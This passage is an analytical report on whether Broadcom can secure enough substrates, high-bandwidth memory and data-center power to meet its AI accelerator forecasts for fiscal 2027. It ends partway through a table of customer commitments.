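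Plans for the plant are much older than Tan's claims about supply. EDB's *AST breaks ground on Singapore facility to produce high-end substrates* (2024), a release from Singapore's economic development agency, described AST as a TOPPAN subsidiary that Broadcom was supporting. AST aimed to start production by the end of 2026, and Evertiq later reported a similar target of "high-value manufacturing" by late 2026. Kawwas said Broadcom and its partner had brought the facility online three months early, but he apparently meant its opening, not volume production. He also said it was "delivering vital relief", although the main production had yet to start.

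A start in late 2026 matches Tan's statement that the plant would begin to supply Broadcom in fiscal 2027. Its contribution will probably be small at first. New plants for these substrates usually have yields below 70% while increasing production, according to yam News's *新加坡首座高階晶片基板廠啟用* (2026). Customers must also approve substrates from a new factory before using them in volume, and a substrate must reach the packaging line at least several weeks before Broadcom can sell the finished chip. Most of the plant's useful output for fiscal 2027 would therefore come between the spring and late summer of 2027.

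Broadcom may not get all of the plant's output, because TOPPAN's main customers also include Intel, AMD and Nvidia, according to Yam News. But Broadcom should have a strong claim on it, since it is TOPPAN's largest customer for these substrates and the partners tied the plant to the needs of Broadcom's next products.

TOPPAN's older site in Niigata, Japan, may well matter more than Singapore in fiscal 2027. In December 2025 the company completed a new line there and aimed to start mass production by the end of its fiscal year, in March 2026, according to Evertiq's *Toppan boosts FC-BGA substrate production for AI chips* (2025). The line can handle substrates too large for the industry's standard trays, according to WhatTheyThink's *Bolstering high-end substrate production capabilities to meet semiconductor needs*. If the line started on time, it was at least eight months ahead of Singapore.

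### "Locked up" in March and a bottleneck in September

When Tan called substrates a bottleneck in September, he was including Broadcom's own supply. Later in the call, he said substrate problems were leading Broadcom to build its own capacity.

The simplest explanation is that the capacity Tan called secured in March 2026 already included the Singapore plant. The plant had then been under construction for two years and production was due by the end of the year, so Broadcom would naturally have counted it in a plan that ran through 2028. Tan could call that capacity secured because Broadcom had a claim on it, and still call substrates a bottleneck in September because the plant had not yet produced any.

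Higher demand probably also explains some of the change. A substrate supply that was sufficient for the March plan could easily have limited the larger September plan. Broadcom could face this shortage even with its T-glass secured, because a substrate maker with plenty of glass cloth can still lack plating lines or lose a third of its output to defects.

It is also possible that Tan overstated the position in March and that Broadcom had less than it needed even for the original plan. The purchase commitments in Broadcom's accounts can't rule this out, since they don't separate substrates from other parts. But the plant's history makes an overstatement less likely, because Broadcom was working on the problem long before the shortage became widely known, and AST has kept to its schedule so far.

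In either case, part of the secured supply depends on a new factory working well. Suppose Broadcom is counting on Singapore for the substrates for 10% of its 5.5 million accelerators in fiscal 2027 and receives none. It would be 550,000 accelerators short, which would be worth about $8.4 billion at the third-quarter price. AI revenue would be nearly $107 billion, below the September forecast but still above the $100 billion that Tan promised in March. Broadcom would have to lose almost 1 million accelerators, or about 18% of the total, to a lack of substrates alone before AI revenue fell below $100 billion.

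## High-bandwidth memory

Only three companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in large volumes: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. In their latest results, all three said they had sold all or most of their HBM for 2027. Broadcom can't make up much of a shortfall with new orders now, so Tan's claim depends on how much HBM it has already reserved.

### How HBM is built

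HBM uses DRAM, the type of memory where PCs and servers hold the data they are working on. In a PC, DRAM chips lie side by side on a small circuit board some distance from the processor. HBM makers stack the chips instead, so far more wires can reach them in the same space.

The maker starts with a wafer of DRAM dies. It etches thousands of narrow holes into each die and fills them with copper, then grinds the wafer from the back until the copper shows and the silicon is a few hundredths of a millimeter thick. It stacks 8 or 12 of these dies and joins the copper columns with tiny bumps. The finished stack is less than a millimeter tall, and a base die at the bottom passes data between the stack and the accelerator.

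A stack of HBM3E, the generation most accelerators used in 2025, has 1,024 data lines and can move more than 1 terabyte per second. An ordinary server memory module has 64 data lines and moves about 50 gigabytes per second. HBM4, the newest generation, doubles the data lines to 2,048.

Stacking also multiplies the effect of defects. If each layer bonds correctly 99% of the time, 92% of 8-layer stacks will work, but only 89% of 12-layer ones. A bad bond usually ruins the good dies around it. Better yields therefore increase HBM output without a new factory. SK Hynix said in October that its HBM4 yields had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

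### Why inference depends on memory speed

Inference means running a trained model to answer requests. A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the accelerator has to read the model's weights (the billions of numbers set during training) from memory.

Google's Ironwood TPU can do about 4,600 trillion 8-bit operations per second and read about 7.4 terabytes per second from memory, which is over 600 operations for each byte read. Producing one token for one user takes only about two operations per weight, and a weight is typically one byte, so the processor would be waiting for memory more than 99% of the time.

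Operators reduce the waiting by serving many users at once, so that the chip can read each weight once and use it for all of them. This works less well for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results the model has computed from a user's text. Every user has a separate cache, which grows with the length of the text, and the chip has to read it for each new token. Long documents and multistep tasks can fill the memory and limit how many users a chip can serve, even if it has computing power to spare.

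Google's TPU 8i has 288 gigabytes of HBM, compared with 192 for Ironwood, and can read it at about 8.6 terabytes per second, so reading all of it takes about 33 milliseconds. If the chip has to read everything once per token, no user can get more than about 30 tokens a second, however fast the compute dies are. According to StatementDog, Tan said in September that the TPU 8i, like Ironwood, was optimized for inference. A shortage of HBM would therefore affect the feature that the chip's customers probably care about most.

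### Why more HBM means less of other memory

An HBM3E die stores 24 gigabits in roughly 120 square millimeters. A modern die of DDR5, the ordinary memory in new servers and PCs, stores about twice as much in the same area. HBM needs the extra space for its copper columns and for the circuits that let it send so much data at once. Makers also lose more HBM to defects when they stack and test it. Micron has estimated that these effects together make a gigabyte of HBM3E use about as much wafer capacity as three gigabytes of DDR5, and it expects the ratio to rise with later generations.

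HBM and ordinary DRAM can share much of the same equipment, so a maker that produces more of one usually produces less of the other until it adds factory space. Its choice depends partly on profit, and ordinary DRAM was more profitable for much of 2026. In the spring, Samsung said ordinary DRAM had higher margins than HBM, though it expected the gap to narrow in 2027, according to S&P Global (2026).

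This was a risk for Broadcom. If HBM had stayed less profitable, its makers would have had a reason to supply only what their contracts required, but they raised its price instead. Kim Woo-hyun, SK Hynix's finance chief, said in October that the terms for 2027 would shrink the profit gap significantly (박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "내년 HBM 가격·물량 협의 완료…HBM4 가치 반영*). Micron also said that the gap was closing because its 2027 HBM prices were sharply higher.

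### Memory for a million accelerators

The research firm TrendForce forecast in 2025 that the industry would ship more than 30 billion gigabits of HBM in 2026, or about 3.75 billion gigabytes. No comparable figure for 2027 is firmly established. Growth of a third would bring the total to 5 billion gigabytes, and growth of 60% to 6 billion.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8i |
|---|---|---|
| HBM per accelerator | 192 GB | 288 GB |
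| Probable arrangement | 8 stacks of 24 GB | 8 stacks of 36 GB |
| Stacks per million accelerators | 8 million | 8 million |
| DRAM dies per million accelerators | 64 million | 96 million |
| HBM per million accelerators | 192 million GB | 288 million GB |
| Share of 3.75 billion GB (2026) | 5.1% | 7.7% |
| Share of 5 billion GB (2027, slower growth) | 3.8% | 5.8% |
| Share of 6 billion GB (2027, faster growth) | 3.2% | 4.8% |

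If all of the 5.5 million accelerators estimated for fiscal 2027 have as much memory as the TPU 8i, they will need about 1.6 billion gigabytes, in 44 million stacks. That would be 26% to 32% of the world's HBM in 2027. The share would be 19% to 23% for 4 million accelerators and 38% to 46% for 8 million. The true need is probably a little lower, since some of the chips will be Ironwood TPUs, which have less memory.

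HBM looks harder to get than wafers or packaging. The roughly 800,000 TPUs that Epoch AI estimated for the third quarter of 2026 needed about 150 million gigabytes of HBM if they were mostly Ironwood, or about 600 million a year at that rate. Broadcom would need about a billion more gigabytes in fiscal 2027. Total industry output would grow by 1.25 billion to 2.25 billion gigabytes, so Broadcom alone would take roughly 40% to 80% of the increase, compared with about a third of TSMC's additional packaging capacity. Broadcom's share of the HBM increase would be smaller if HBM makers have beaten the 2025 forecast, which is quite possible given how much prices have risen.

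These amounts also make it less likely that Broadcom has secured enough for the 10 gigawatts its customers want in 2027. At 1,000 to 1,500 watts per chip, 10 gigawatts of TPU 8i would need 1.9 billion to 2.9 billion gigabytes of HBM, or about a third to more than half of the world's supply. Nvidia is unlikely to leave that much for a competitor. Anthropic's planned 5 gigawatts would need half as much HBM.

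By the formula used for compute dies, a wafer holds about 530 DRAM dies of 120 square millimeters. If 65% of them end up in working stacks, a million TPU 8i chips need 280,000 DRAM wafers, nearly six times the number of leading-edge wafers needed for their compute dies. If a gigabyte of HBM takes three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of DDR5, the capacity used for 1.6 billion gigabytes of HBM could instead make about 4.8 billion gigabytes of DDR5. That is enough to put 16 gigabytes in 300 million PCs, roughly a year's sales.

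The TPU 8i probably uses HBM3E, because its reading speed works out at about 1.1 terabytes per second for each stack, around half of what HBM4 can do. This helps Broadcom because memory makers have generally produced the base dies for HBM3E themselves, so these stacks don't add to the demand for TSMC's N3 wafers. Broadcom also doesn't have to compete for the stacks in Nvidia's newest GPUs, which use HBM4.

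But the makers are shifting to HBM4. SK Hynix expected HBM4 to overtake HBM3E in shipments and revenue in the fourth quarter of 2026, according to *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026). HBM4 already made up 60% of Samsung's HBM revenue in the third quarter. Broadcom needs at least some of the makers to keep producing large amounts of HBM3E through most of 2027, and a long-term contract would be the natural way to ensure that.

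### What the three makers have sold

SK Hynix, which reported its results on 28 October, has long-term agreements with 14 large customers, including major cloud companies. The agreements usually last five years and cover more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to 董 (2026), in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. The company said its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but this includes orders still under negotiation. It had settled HBM volumes and prices for 2027 with its main customers.

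Samsung said a day later that it had sold all its 2027 HBM at its target prices and that customers kept asking for more. 권 (2026) also reported in *삼성전자 "내년 HBM 완판…메모리 장기계약 10곳 추가 협상"* that Samsung lacked the capacity to meet all requests to extend and enlarge existing contracts.

Micron reported on 30 September that it had contracts for most of its 2027 HBM and that customers had committed to more than 75% of its total output for that year (鲍, 2026, *美光电话会*).

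| | SK Hynix | Samsung | Micron |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM for 2027 | Volumes and prices agreed with main customers | Sold out | Most under contract |
| Long-term memory agreements | 14 customers | 10 customers, with 10 more in talks | 26 agreements |
| Length | Usually five years | Multiyear | Some run to 2031 |
| Expected shortage | Until 2030 | Continuing in 2028 | Tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026 |

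Memory makers have a commercial reason to talk about shortages, which help them raise prices and persuade customers to sign long contracts. But their profits show that buyers believe them, since companies rarely pay such high prices for something they can easily buy elsewhere. SK Hynix had an operating margin of 80% in the third quarter, and Micron had a gross margin of 87%, according to Evertiq's *Memory boom* (2026).

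The contracts bind buyers more tightly than memory contracts used to. Micron's are "take-or-pay", so the customer must pay even if it no longer wants the memory. Platform Aeronaut's *MU 3Q26 transcript*, from Micron's June call, shows that the largest agreements generally set a floor price and cap the price of existing products at that quarter's market level. By the end of September, customers had backed Micron's agreements with $32 billion of financial commitments, mostly cash deposits. SK Hynix also takes deposits, and its prices move within agreed bands.

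According to its accounts, Broadcom had at most $4.7 billion of deposits with all its suppliers in early May, and probably far less. So Broadcom either obtained its HBM on easier terms, paid after May, or left its customers to pay the deposits. Micron's figure may also consist mainly of deposits for other memory, because Micron discussed its HBM contracts separately.

Little new capacity will arrive in time for fiscal 2027. SK Hynix expects its M15X factory in Cheongju, which will make more HBM4, to reach full output by the end of 2026. It plans to open the first factory at its new Yongin site in 2027, but the DRAM made there must still be stacked, packaged and tested before Broadcom can sell it. Micron plans to spend about $25 billion in the first half of its 2027 fiscal year and more in the second, with most of the increase going into buildings. Samsung said construction and tool installation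 would keep supply tight even if the industry spent more. It also said the next types of HBM, HBM4E and HBM5, would have larger dies, which means fewer per wafer.

### Who buys the HBM

CRN reported that Broadcom doesn't supply memory, based on Tan's remark about the system memory in AI servers, "which we don't supply necessarily but our customers have to secure too." The remark did not cover HBM.

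Thuener's remark about margins makes it very likely that Broadcom buys the HBM, though Tan never said so outright. If Google or Anthropic bought the stacks and sent them for packaging, the cost would normally stay out of Broadcom's accounts, and more memory per chip would not lower its gross margin.

Suppose an accelerator sells for $15,200 with a 61% gross margin, and the price of its 288 gigabytes of HBM then rises by $5 per gigabyte. If Broadcom adds the extra $1,440 to the accelerator's price, it earns the same gross profit per chip, but its gross margin falls to about 56%.

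Customers may still be closely involved, because a large buyer often negotiates volumes and prices directly with the memory maker and then has its chip supplier place the orders. Google is big enough to do this, and cloud companies are among SK Hynix's 14 long-term customers. Broadcom would then pay for the HBM, but Google would control the allocation, and Broadcom might not be free to give unused stacks to Anthropic. That would matter if Google does cut its TPU 8i order by a million units, as Ming-Chi Kuo reported, because those chips account for 8 million stacks. If Broadcom controls the stacks, the cut is less of a problem, since HBM3E is fairly standard and the same stacks can go into the TPUs Anthropic is due to receive.

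Press reports on the three makers' results don't name Broadcom or Google as a customer. The best public evidence linking Broadcom to any of them is its reported memorandum of understanding with Samsung. The memorandum may not be mostly about memory, but memory is the most likely way for its value to exceed $200 billion. At an assumed $10 to $15 per gigabyte, Broadcom's HBM for fiscal 2027 would cost $16 billion to $24 billion, and the amount could easily double in fiscal 2028. The makers' 2027 contracts would be much better evidence.

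### Whether Broadcom had secured HBM in March

Tan's March claim covered HBM through 2028, but HBM makers and their customers have usually agreed on volumes and prices a year at a time. At the end of September, Micron still had some 2027 HBM left to contract and said most of its talks with customers were by then about 2028. It would be surprising if Broadcom had settled both the quantity and the price of its 2028 HBM by March.

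Broadcom could still have agreed on a quantity of memory without fixing the price. A memory maker planning its factories has good reason to promise a large customer a certain number of stacks and settle the price later. Broadcom's $128.1 billion of purchase commitments in May could include such contracts, because the company's definition requires price terms but allows them to be variable.

An open memory price could reduce Broadcom's profit but would not stop it from reaching $115 billion of revenue. Each additional $5 per gigabyte would add about $8 billion to its costs in fiscal 2027, whereas a 20% increase in TSMC's wafer prices would add at most $1.3 billion. If Broadcom can pass the higher memory cost on to customers, its revenue would rise, helping it reach the forecast without shipping more chips.

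Extra supply is less certain, although Tan said in June that Broadcom could generally get more. SK Hynix said in October that customers were asking for more than twice what it could supply. Samsung had no 2027 HBM left to sell. A buyer that wants more than its contract provides now depends on better yields or on another customer giving up some of its supply.

Buyers can also put less HBM on each chip. SK Hynix said that some customers were switching from 12-layer stacks to 8-layer ones so that they could equip more accelerators. With 8-layer stacks of the same dies, a TPU 8i would have 192 gigabytes instead of 288, and the same number of DRAM dies would be enough for 50% more chips. Each chip would serve fewer users, and Google or Anthropic would have to test and accept the new version. But if Broadcom fell 10% or 20% short of HBM, its sales might fall by a smaller percentage.

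### Memory for the servers

Customers' own need for system memory is a separate risk. Every TPU server contains ordinary processors that prepare data and manage the accelerators, and these processors need DDR5. SK Hynix expects cloud companies to increase their capital spending by more than 60% in 2027, while DRAM volumes grow by only around 25%. Some of the spending will go toward higher prices, but data centers will probably also take memory from other buyers.

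That has already begun. Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory* reported that Micron's unit for PCs and similar devices was its only one to ship less memory in the latest quarter. AI developers can afford to outbid PC makers, and the DDR5 in a TPU server costs much less than the accelerators that would sit idle without it. Google and Meta also buy so much memory for their other servers that they could move some of it to their AI clusters. Anthropic and OpenAI have less memory to redirect and depend more on the companies that build their servers.

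A DDR5 shortage, like a building finished late, would more likely delay Broadcom's next shipment than undo a completed sale.

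## Data-center sites and electricity

Broadcom doesn't build the data centers that house its accelerators. Its customers have to find sites with enough electricity and cooling, usually through a developer and a local power company, which can take longer than getting the chips.

### What a site needs and how long it takes

A developer needs land close to a high-capacity power line and fiber-optic cables. Local officials have to approve the building, and a gas plant or a large set of diesel backup generators normally requires an air-quality permit. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, reports in *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* that communities are increasingly opposing data centers because they worry about electricity prices and the environment.

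Electricity travels to the site at very high voltage, which wastes less of it on the way. A large transformer at the edge of the site lowers the voltage, and smaller ones lower it again near the servers. Switchgear (cabinets of circuit breakers) directs the current and cuts it off if something fails. Batteries supply power during an outage until the backup generators start. They also smooth the demand from AI servers, which can swing by more than half of the servers' rated capacity within a second.

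Chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. In the newest data centers, pumps circulate liquid that carries heat from the chips to cooling units outside. The IEA estimated that by 2027 a single rack could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. Some racks weigh more than a pickup truck. A customer therefore can't always avoid a delay by installing new accelerators in an older data center with spare electricity.

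| What the site needs | Typical wait in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Land and permits | Several months to two years |
| Building | One to two years |
| Cooling equipment | Six months to a year |
| Switchgear | One to two years |
| Large transformers | Two to three years |
| Grid connection | One to three years in much of the United States, up to seven in the busiest areas |
| New transmission lines | Four to eight years |
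| Gas turbines | About five years |

*The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter currentclimatedp, gives the IEA's figures for transformers and gas turbines. The range for transmission lines comes from a 2025 IEA report and applies to advanced economies. The other figures are rough ranges that vary widely by place and supplier. The power company Dominion Energy warned in 2024 that a large new connection in Northern Virginia, which has more data centers than anywhere else, could take up to seven years.

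The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) includes memory and advanced packaging alongside this power equipment in a timeline of bottlenecks. The wait for high-end memory is one to two years, shorter than the wait for a large transformer.

Developers can do much of this work at the same time, so the longest wait matters more than the total. A large transformer ordered in December 2026 would arrive between the end of 2028 and the end of 2029, after Broadcom's fiscal 2028 ends. Developers must already have ordered the transformers for most of the sites that will hold Broadcom's 2027 chips, probably in 2024 or 2025. TSMC can still add some packaging capacity for the last months of fiscal 2027, but customers have little chance of adding a large new site in time, and the sites they are already building cannot open early.

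A developer can get power sooner by buying a bitcoin mine, a closed power plant or an old factory that already has a grid connection. It can also accept a "non-firm" connection, which lets the power company reduce the supply when the grid is under strain.

Another option is to generate electricity on the site, usually from natural gas. But generators break down and need maintenance, so a reliable on-site gas supply requires 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the data center's demand, according to the IEA. Ten gigawatts of compute would need 13 to 17 gigawatts of generators. Developers have proposed 70 gigawatts of on-site power, nearly all of it in the United States, but only 5.6 gigawatts is under construction, according to currentclimatedp. If all 5.6 gigawatts were gas-fired and started up in 2027, they could reliably run 3.3 to 4.3 gigawatts of data centers, and Broadcom's customers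 would share that capacity with other data-center operators.

### Ten gigawatts in proportion

Broadcom's planned 2027 deployments total 10 gigawatts of hardware, which would use about 88 terawatt-hours of electricity if it ran at full power all year. That would add 18% to the roughly 485 terawatt-hours that all the world's data centers used in 2025.

The IEA now projects that data centers will use roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year by 2030 under governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Earlier in 2026, the agency projected 950 terawatt-hours.

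Few data centers run at full power all year, because some servers are idle or under repair and operators fill new buildings gradually. A site's load factor is its average power use as a share of its maximum.

| Load factor | Annual use of 10 gigawatts | Compared with all data centers in 2025 | Compared with the 2030 projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 88 TWh | 18% | 9% |
| 80% | 70 TWh | 14% | 7% |
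| 60% | 53 TWh | 11% | 5% |

The chips will also use much less than this in 2027, because most will run for only part of the year. If customers installed the 10 gigawatts at an even pace through the year and ran the chips at an 80% load factor, the chips would use about 35 terawatt-hours in 2027. Tan expects more of the shipments in the second half, which would lower the figure further. However, if Tan's gigawatts exclude cooling and other building loads, the totals should be perhaps 10% to 30% higher.

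A lower load factor saves fuel but does little to shorten the wait for a grid connection. The wires and transformers still have to carry the site's peak, even if demand reaches that level for only a few hours a week.

The IEA's projection also helps test whether the customers' plans are realistic. If data centers' electricity use grows by the same percentage each year from 485 terawatt-hours in 2025 to 1,000 in 2030, it will be about 560 in 2026 and 750 in 2028. The 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 would run for the whole of 2028. At load factors of 60% to 80%, they would account for 28% to 37% of the growth in all data centers' use between 2026 and 2028. That is a large share for one chip company's customers, but it is possible.

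The plans for 2027 and 2028 together are much harder to fit within the IEA's projected growth. They total 30 gigawatts, which would use 158 to 210 terawatt-hours in 2029, or 52% to 69% of the growth since 2026. All the new sites for Nvidia's GPUs, Amazon's and Microsoft's own chips, and ordinary computing would have to share the rest. Either the IEA's projection is too low or a good part of the 30 gigawatts will arrive late. The projection could well be too low, since the agency has already raised it once in 2026. But it accounts for bottlenecks in equipment and grid connections, the same problems that would delay Broadcom's customers.

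### What the IEA found in November

The higher projection comes from the IEA's *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026. According to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026), the IEA identified delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the local grids can support, and the IEA doesn't expect developers to build them all. In some of the main growth markets, the planned data centers would need more electricity than current peak demand there, according to 张.

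Morales (2026), in *AI data center power demand will double by 2030*, reported that the IEA counted 93 large AI sites with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts. That averages a little over half a gigawatt per site, so Broadcom's customers would need the equivalent of about 19 average-sized sites for their 2027 chips. Morales called power grids, rather than chips, the real bottleneck, but the IEA's own list of bottlenecks also includes packaging and memory.

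The large number of applications adds to the delay. Officials and grid operators have to study each request, and the backlog is holding up connections and other approvals, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Developers sometimes apply in several places for a data center they intend to build only once. Energize's *Rising electricity demand exposes global grid investment shortfall* gives an often-quoted figure of more than 2,500 gigawatts stuck in connection queues worldwide, but this is a poor measure of the data-center backlog because it also includes renewable power plants and energy storage.

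The IEA warned in an earlier report that strain on grids could delay as many as a fifth of data-center projects, according to ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan*. If a fifth of the 10 gigawatts planned for 2027 were late, customers would still have room for 8. Broadcom's $115 billion forecast probably represents 6 to 8 gigawatts, so it could still be met with that many delays. The original March forecast of $100 billion would take about 5.2 to 7 gigawatts on the same basis. Between 3 and 4.8 gigawatts of the planned sites could therefore miss fiscal 2027 before a lack of space alone put the March forecast out of reach.

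That calculation assumes Broadcom can send chips to whichever sites are ready, which is only partly true. It also treats Broadcom's customers as average builders, when they are probably better. They include some of the richest companies in the world, and TSMC's staff found the cloud companies well prepared when they checked on construction and power. Large AI sites have also been opening quickly. The IEA, which tracks them by satellite, found their capacity had more than tripled in 18 months.

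### From an advantage to a worry

Tan's comments about sites changed during 2026. In June he said customers were ordering early because they had to wait for power and buildings, not because Broadcom's components were in short supply. Customers also had to arrange the connections that carry a model's answers to users across the country.

Tan presented the early orders as good for Broadcom because they gave it "the benefit now of a lot of lead time," according to MarketBeat. But he also said the orders were not for immediate delivery and "some are hope to have." Some of the June orders therefore depended on sites that were not ready, although Tan didn't say how many.

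By September the same delays had led Tan to wonder whether the chips would be "deployed on a timely basis," CRN reported. The $230 billion forecast for fiscal 2028 was based partly on which customers' sites would be ready that year. Tan told a Goldman Sachs conference in September that sites with power were less predictable than wafers, memory or substrates.

Broadcom benefits from emphasizing sites, because it can attribute disappointing sales to late buildings, and a forecast that allows for such delays sounds prudent. But the IEA has no such interest and describes much the same problem. Tan's ranking also makes sense because Broadcom has contracts with its suppliers and deals with them every day, whereas it can only ask customers how construction is going. According to StatementDog's summary of the September call, Broadcom assesses the progress of sites together with its customers.

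Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked on that call how Tan could be sure that site owners would agree to install Broadcom's chips. Anthropic and OpenAI often depend on cloud companies for land, power and buildings, and some of those companies have ties to Nvidia.

"Short term, you're right," Tan replied. He said both developers currently use other companies' cloud services but want to run their own data centers as soon as they can, and that Broadcom was helping them do that. His answer was mostly about the long term, but in fiscal 2027 many of the sites will still belong to others, and a cloud company that has filled a building with Nvidia's GPUs can't offer the same space and power to Broadcom's customers.

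### The sites

In September, Tan went through his customers' capacity in gigawatts but did not name any sites. The developers' announcements provide some of that information. The companies in this table announced the sites between mid-2025 and January 2026, and the sizes and dates are what they planned at the time.

| Customer | Site | Planned size | Power | Planned opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
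| Anthropic (likely) | Lake Mariner, New York | 360 MW | Grid, at a former coal plant | In stages during 2026 |
| Anthropic (likely) | Abernathy, Texas | 168 MW | Grid | Second half of 2026 |
| Anthropic (likely) | Barber Lake, Texas | 207 MW | Grid | From autumn 2026 |
| Anthropic | River Bend, Louisiana | 245 MW | Grid | From the second quarter of 2027 |
| OpenAI | Milam County, Texas | 1,200 MW | Grid and new generation | No firm date |
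| Meta | Prometheus, Ohio | 1,000 MW | Grid and on-site gas | 2026 |
| Meta | Hyperion, Louisiana | More than 2,000 MW | Grid, with new gas plants | In stages to 2030 |
| Google | Armstrong and Haskell counties, Texas | Not disclosed | Solar and batteries beside one site | No firm date |

In November 2025 Anthropic said it would build data centers in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, which sets up and runs AI clusters. Fluidstack had already leased space in those states from TeraWulf and Cipher Mining, two bitcoin miners with grid connections. Google guaranteed part of the rent, which makes TPUs the most likely hardware. In December 2025 a third bitcoin miner, Hut 8, named Anthropic as the user of its River Bend site and said the partnership could eventually grow to about 2.3 gigawatts.

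The four sites total about 980 megawatts of servers, close to the 1 gigawatt of Ironwood TPUs that Broadcom is supplying to Anthropic in 2026. If the New York and Texas buildings have kept to schedule, they should be receiving those chips now. Of the four, only River Bend is planned to open in 2027, so Anthropic's additional 5 gigawatts for that year must go almost entirely into Google's data centers or sites that Anthropic and its partners arranged later.

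This is the largest gap between Broadcom's forecast and the sites in these announcements. The space may still exist, since Anthropic rents many of its TPUs through Google's cloud service and Google rarely announces which customer will use a building. But Anthropic accounts for half of the 10 gigawatts, so the forecast depends heavily on construction that outsiders can't easily link to Anthropic.

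**OpenAI.** When OpenAI and Broadcom announced their partnership in October 2025, they said the chips would go into OpenAI's facilities and those of its partners. OpenAI's best-known site, in Abilene, Texas, uses Nvidia's GPUs. In January 2026 OpenAI chose SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, to build the Milam County site to OpenAI's data-center design. The site's planned 1.2 gigawatts is close to the 1.3 gigawatts of Jalapeño chips due in 2027, but this could be a coincidence, and OpenAI could divide the chips among several sites.

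**Meta.** Prometheus, near Columbus, was due to become Meta's first gigawatt-scale site in 2026. The pipeline company Williams planned two gas plants for it with a combined capacity of 400 megawatts. Hyperion will be larger but take longer to build. In August 2025, Louisiana's utility regulator approved three gas plants, totaling about 2.3 gigawatts, to help supply it. The power company Entergy expected the first to start up in 2028. Meta's main Broadcom order, for 1 gigawatt including networking, leaves more time than the others, since Tan said in June that delivery would start in the second half of 2027. Meta could also put MTIA chips in its many other data centers, since the chips handle everyday work such as choosing which posts and advertisements to show.

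**Google** has the most flexibility. It has run TPUs for about a decade and owns large campuses in Iowa, Nebraska, Ohio, Oklahoma and several other states, so it can send new chips to whichever building is ready. In November 2025, it announced the three Texas campuses listed in the table.

Epoch AI tracks many of the largest AI sites through satellite images, permits and company documents, and estimates their power partly by counting the cooling units outside. In late 2025 it found that gigawatt-scale sites took about one to four years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, and it expected Prometheus to get there during 2026. This tracking can confirm that a building and its cooling exist, but not whether the racks inside contain TPUs, MTIA chips or GPUs.

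A data-center delay would hurt Broadcom more with some customers than with others. If one of Anthropic's sites is late, Google could use the same TPU 8i chips, provided it has room and the contracts allow it, but no other customer can take OpenAI's Jalapeño chips. If the sites for half of OpenAI's 1.3 gigawatts are late and OpenAI refuses the chips, Broadcom would lose $10 billion to $13 billion of sales, at $15 billion to $20 billion per gigawatt. Its AI revenue for fiscal 2027 would then be $102 billion to $105 billion. The loss would be smaller if the $115 billion forecast already accounts for some of that delay.

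### Revenue before power

Under US accounting rules, a company normally records a sale when the customer gains control of the goods, even if the customer isn't using them yet. The usual signs of control are that the customer has legal title and possession, bears the risk of loss and has to pay. If Broadcom ships an accelerator in June 2027 and the customer has no building ready for it until December, Broadcom would still normally count the revenue in fiscal 2027.

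Broadcom might be able to count the sale even while storing the chips at the customer's request. Accounting rules allow this if there is a good reason for the arrangement, the chips are set aside and ready to ship, and Broadcom can't use them for another customer.

Broadcom's results would give only a late and incomplete warning of trouble at the sites, because chips waiting in a customer's warehouse or at a server manufacturer do not appear in Broadcom's inventory. A rise in unpaid bills owed to Broadcom might be a better early sign, if customers tried to delay payment until their data centers opened.

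Customers have good reason to accept some chips a few weeks early rather than risk getting them a few weeks late. At $15,200 per accelerator and 1,000 to 1,500 watts each, the accelerators for 1 gigawatt cost about $10 billion to $15 billion. If they last five years, leaving them idle wastes $170 million to $250 million a month. Tan said in September that an AI developer could earn $30 billion a year in revenue from each gigawatt, or $2.5 billion a month. He was making a sales argument, and revenue is not profit, but even if the figure were much lower, leaving a powered building empty would cost more than leaving the chips in storage.

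A customer would not want the chips a year early, because idle chips tie up cash and lose value as newer chips come out.

Suppose a customer plans to install 1 gigawatt of chips each quarter, but all its buildings open one quarter late. The customer accepts the first gigawatt anyway and stores it. When the first building opens three months later, the stored chips fill it, so the customer doesn't need that quarter's delivery. If it skips the delivery, Broadcom loses $15 billion to $20 billion of revenue for the quarter, at the prices Tan has previously given. If it takes the delivery, it still has a gigawatt of chips in storage and faces the same choice the next quarter.

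Storage can therefore delay the effect of a late building. Broadcom's fiscal 2027 ends in October, and the chips it sells that month still have to be assembled into servers, installed and tested, so they may not need a powered building until early 2028. A delay that begins in the summer of 2027 could leave fiscal 2027 revenue almost unchanged but reduce sales in fiscal 2028, when Broadcom expects them to double.

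A customer's right to postpone deliveries depends on its contract, and those terms are not public. If Broadcom let customers wait, it would still have to pay its suppliers on time under its own purchase commitments.

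## Customers' commitments and how they are financed

A customer whose building is late can store chips for a while, but only if it has agreed to take them and someone can pay for them. The commitments from Broadcom's six XPU customers vary widely in strength. Two of the six, Anthropic and OpenAI, account for most of the gigawatts planned for 2027 but can't yet pay for that much hardware from their own cash flow.

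### What each customer has agreed to

| Customer | Agreement | Date | Strength of the wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Several generations of TPUs, plus networking and rack components through 2031 | April 2026 | "Very substantial" dollar commitment, amount undisclosed |
| Anthropic | 3.5 gigawatts from 2027, later described as 5 | April 2026 | Committed, but dependent on Anthropic's commercial performance |
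| OpenAI | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, part of 10 gigawatts by the end of 2029 | October 2025 and June 2026 | "Contractual commitment" |
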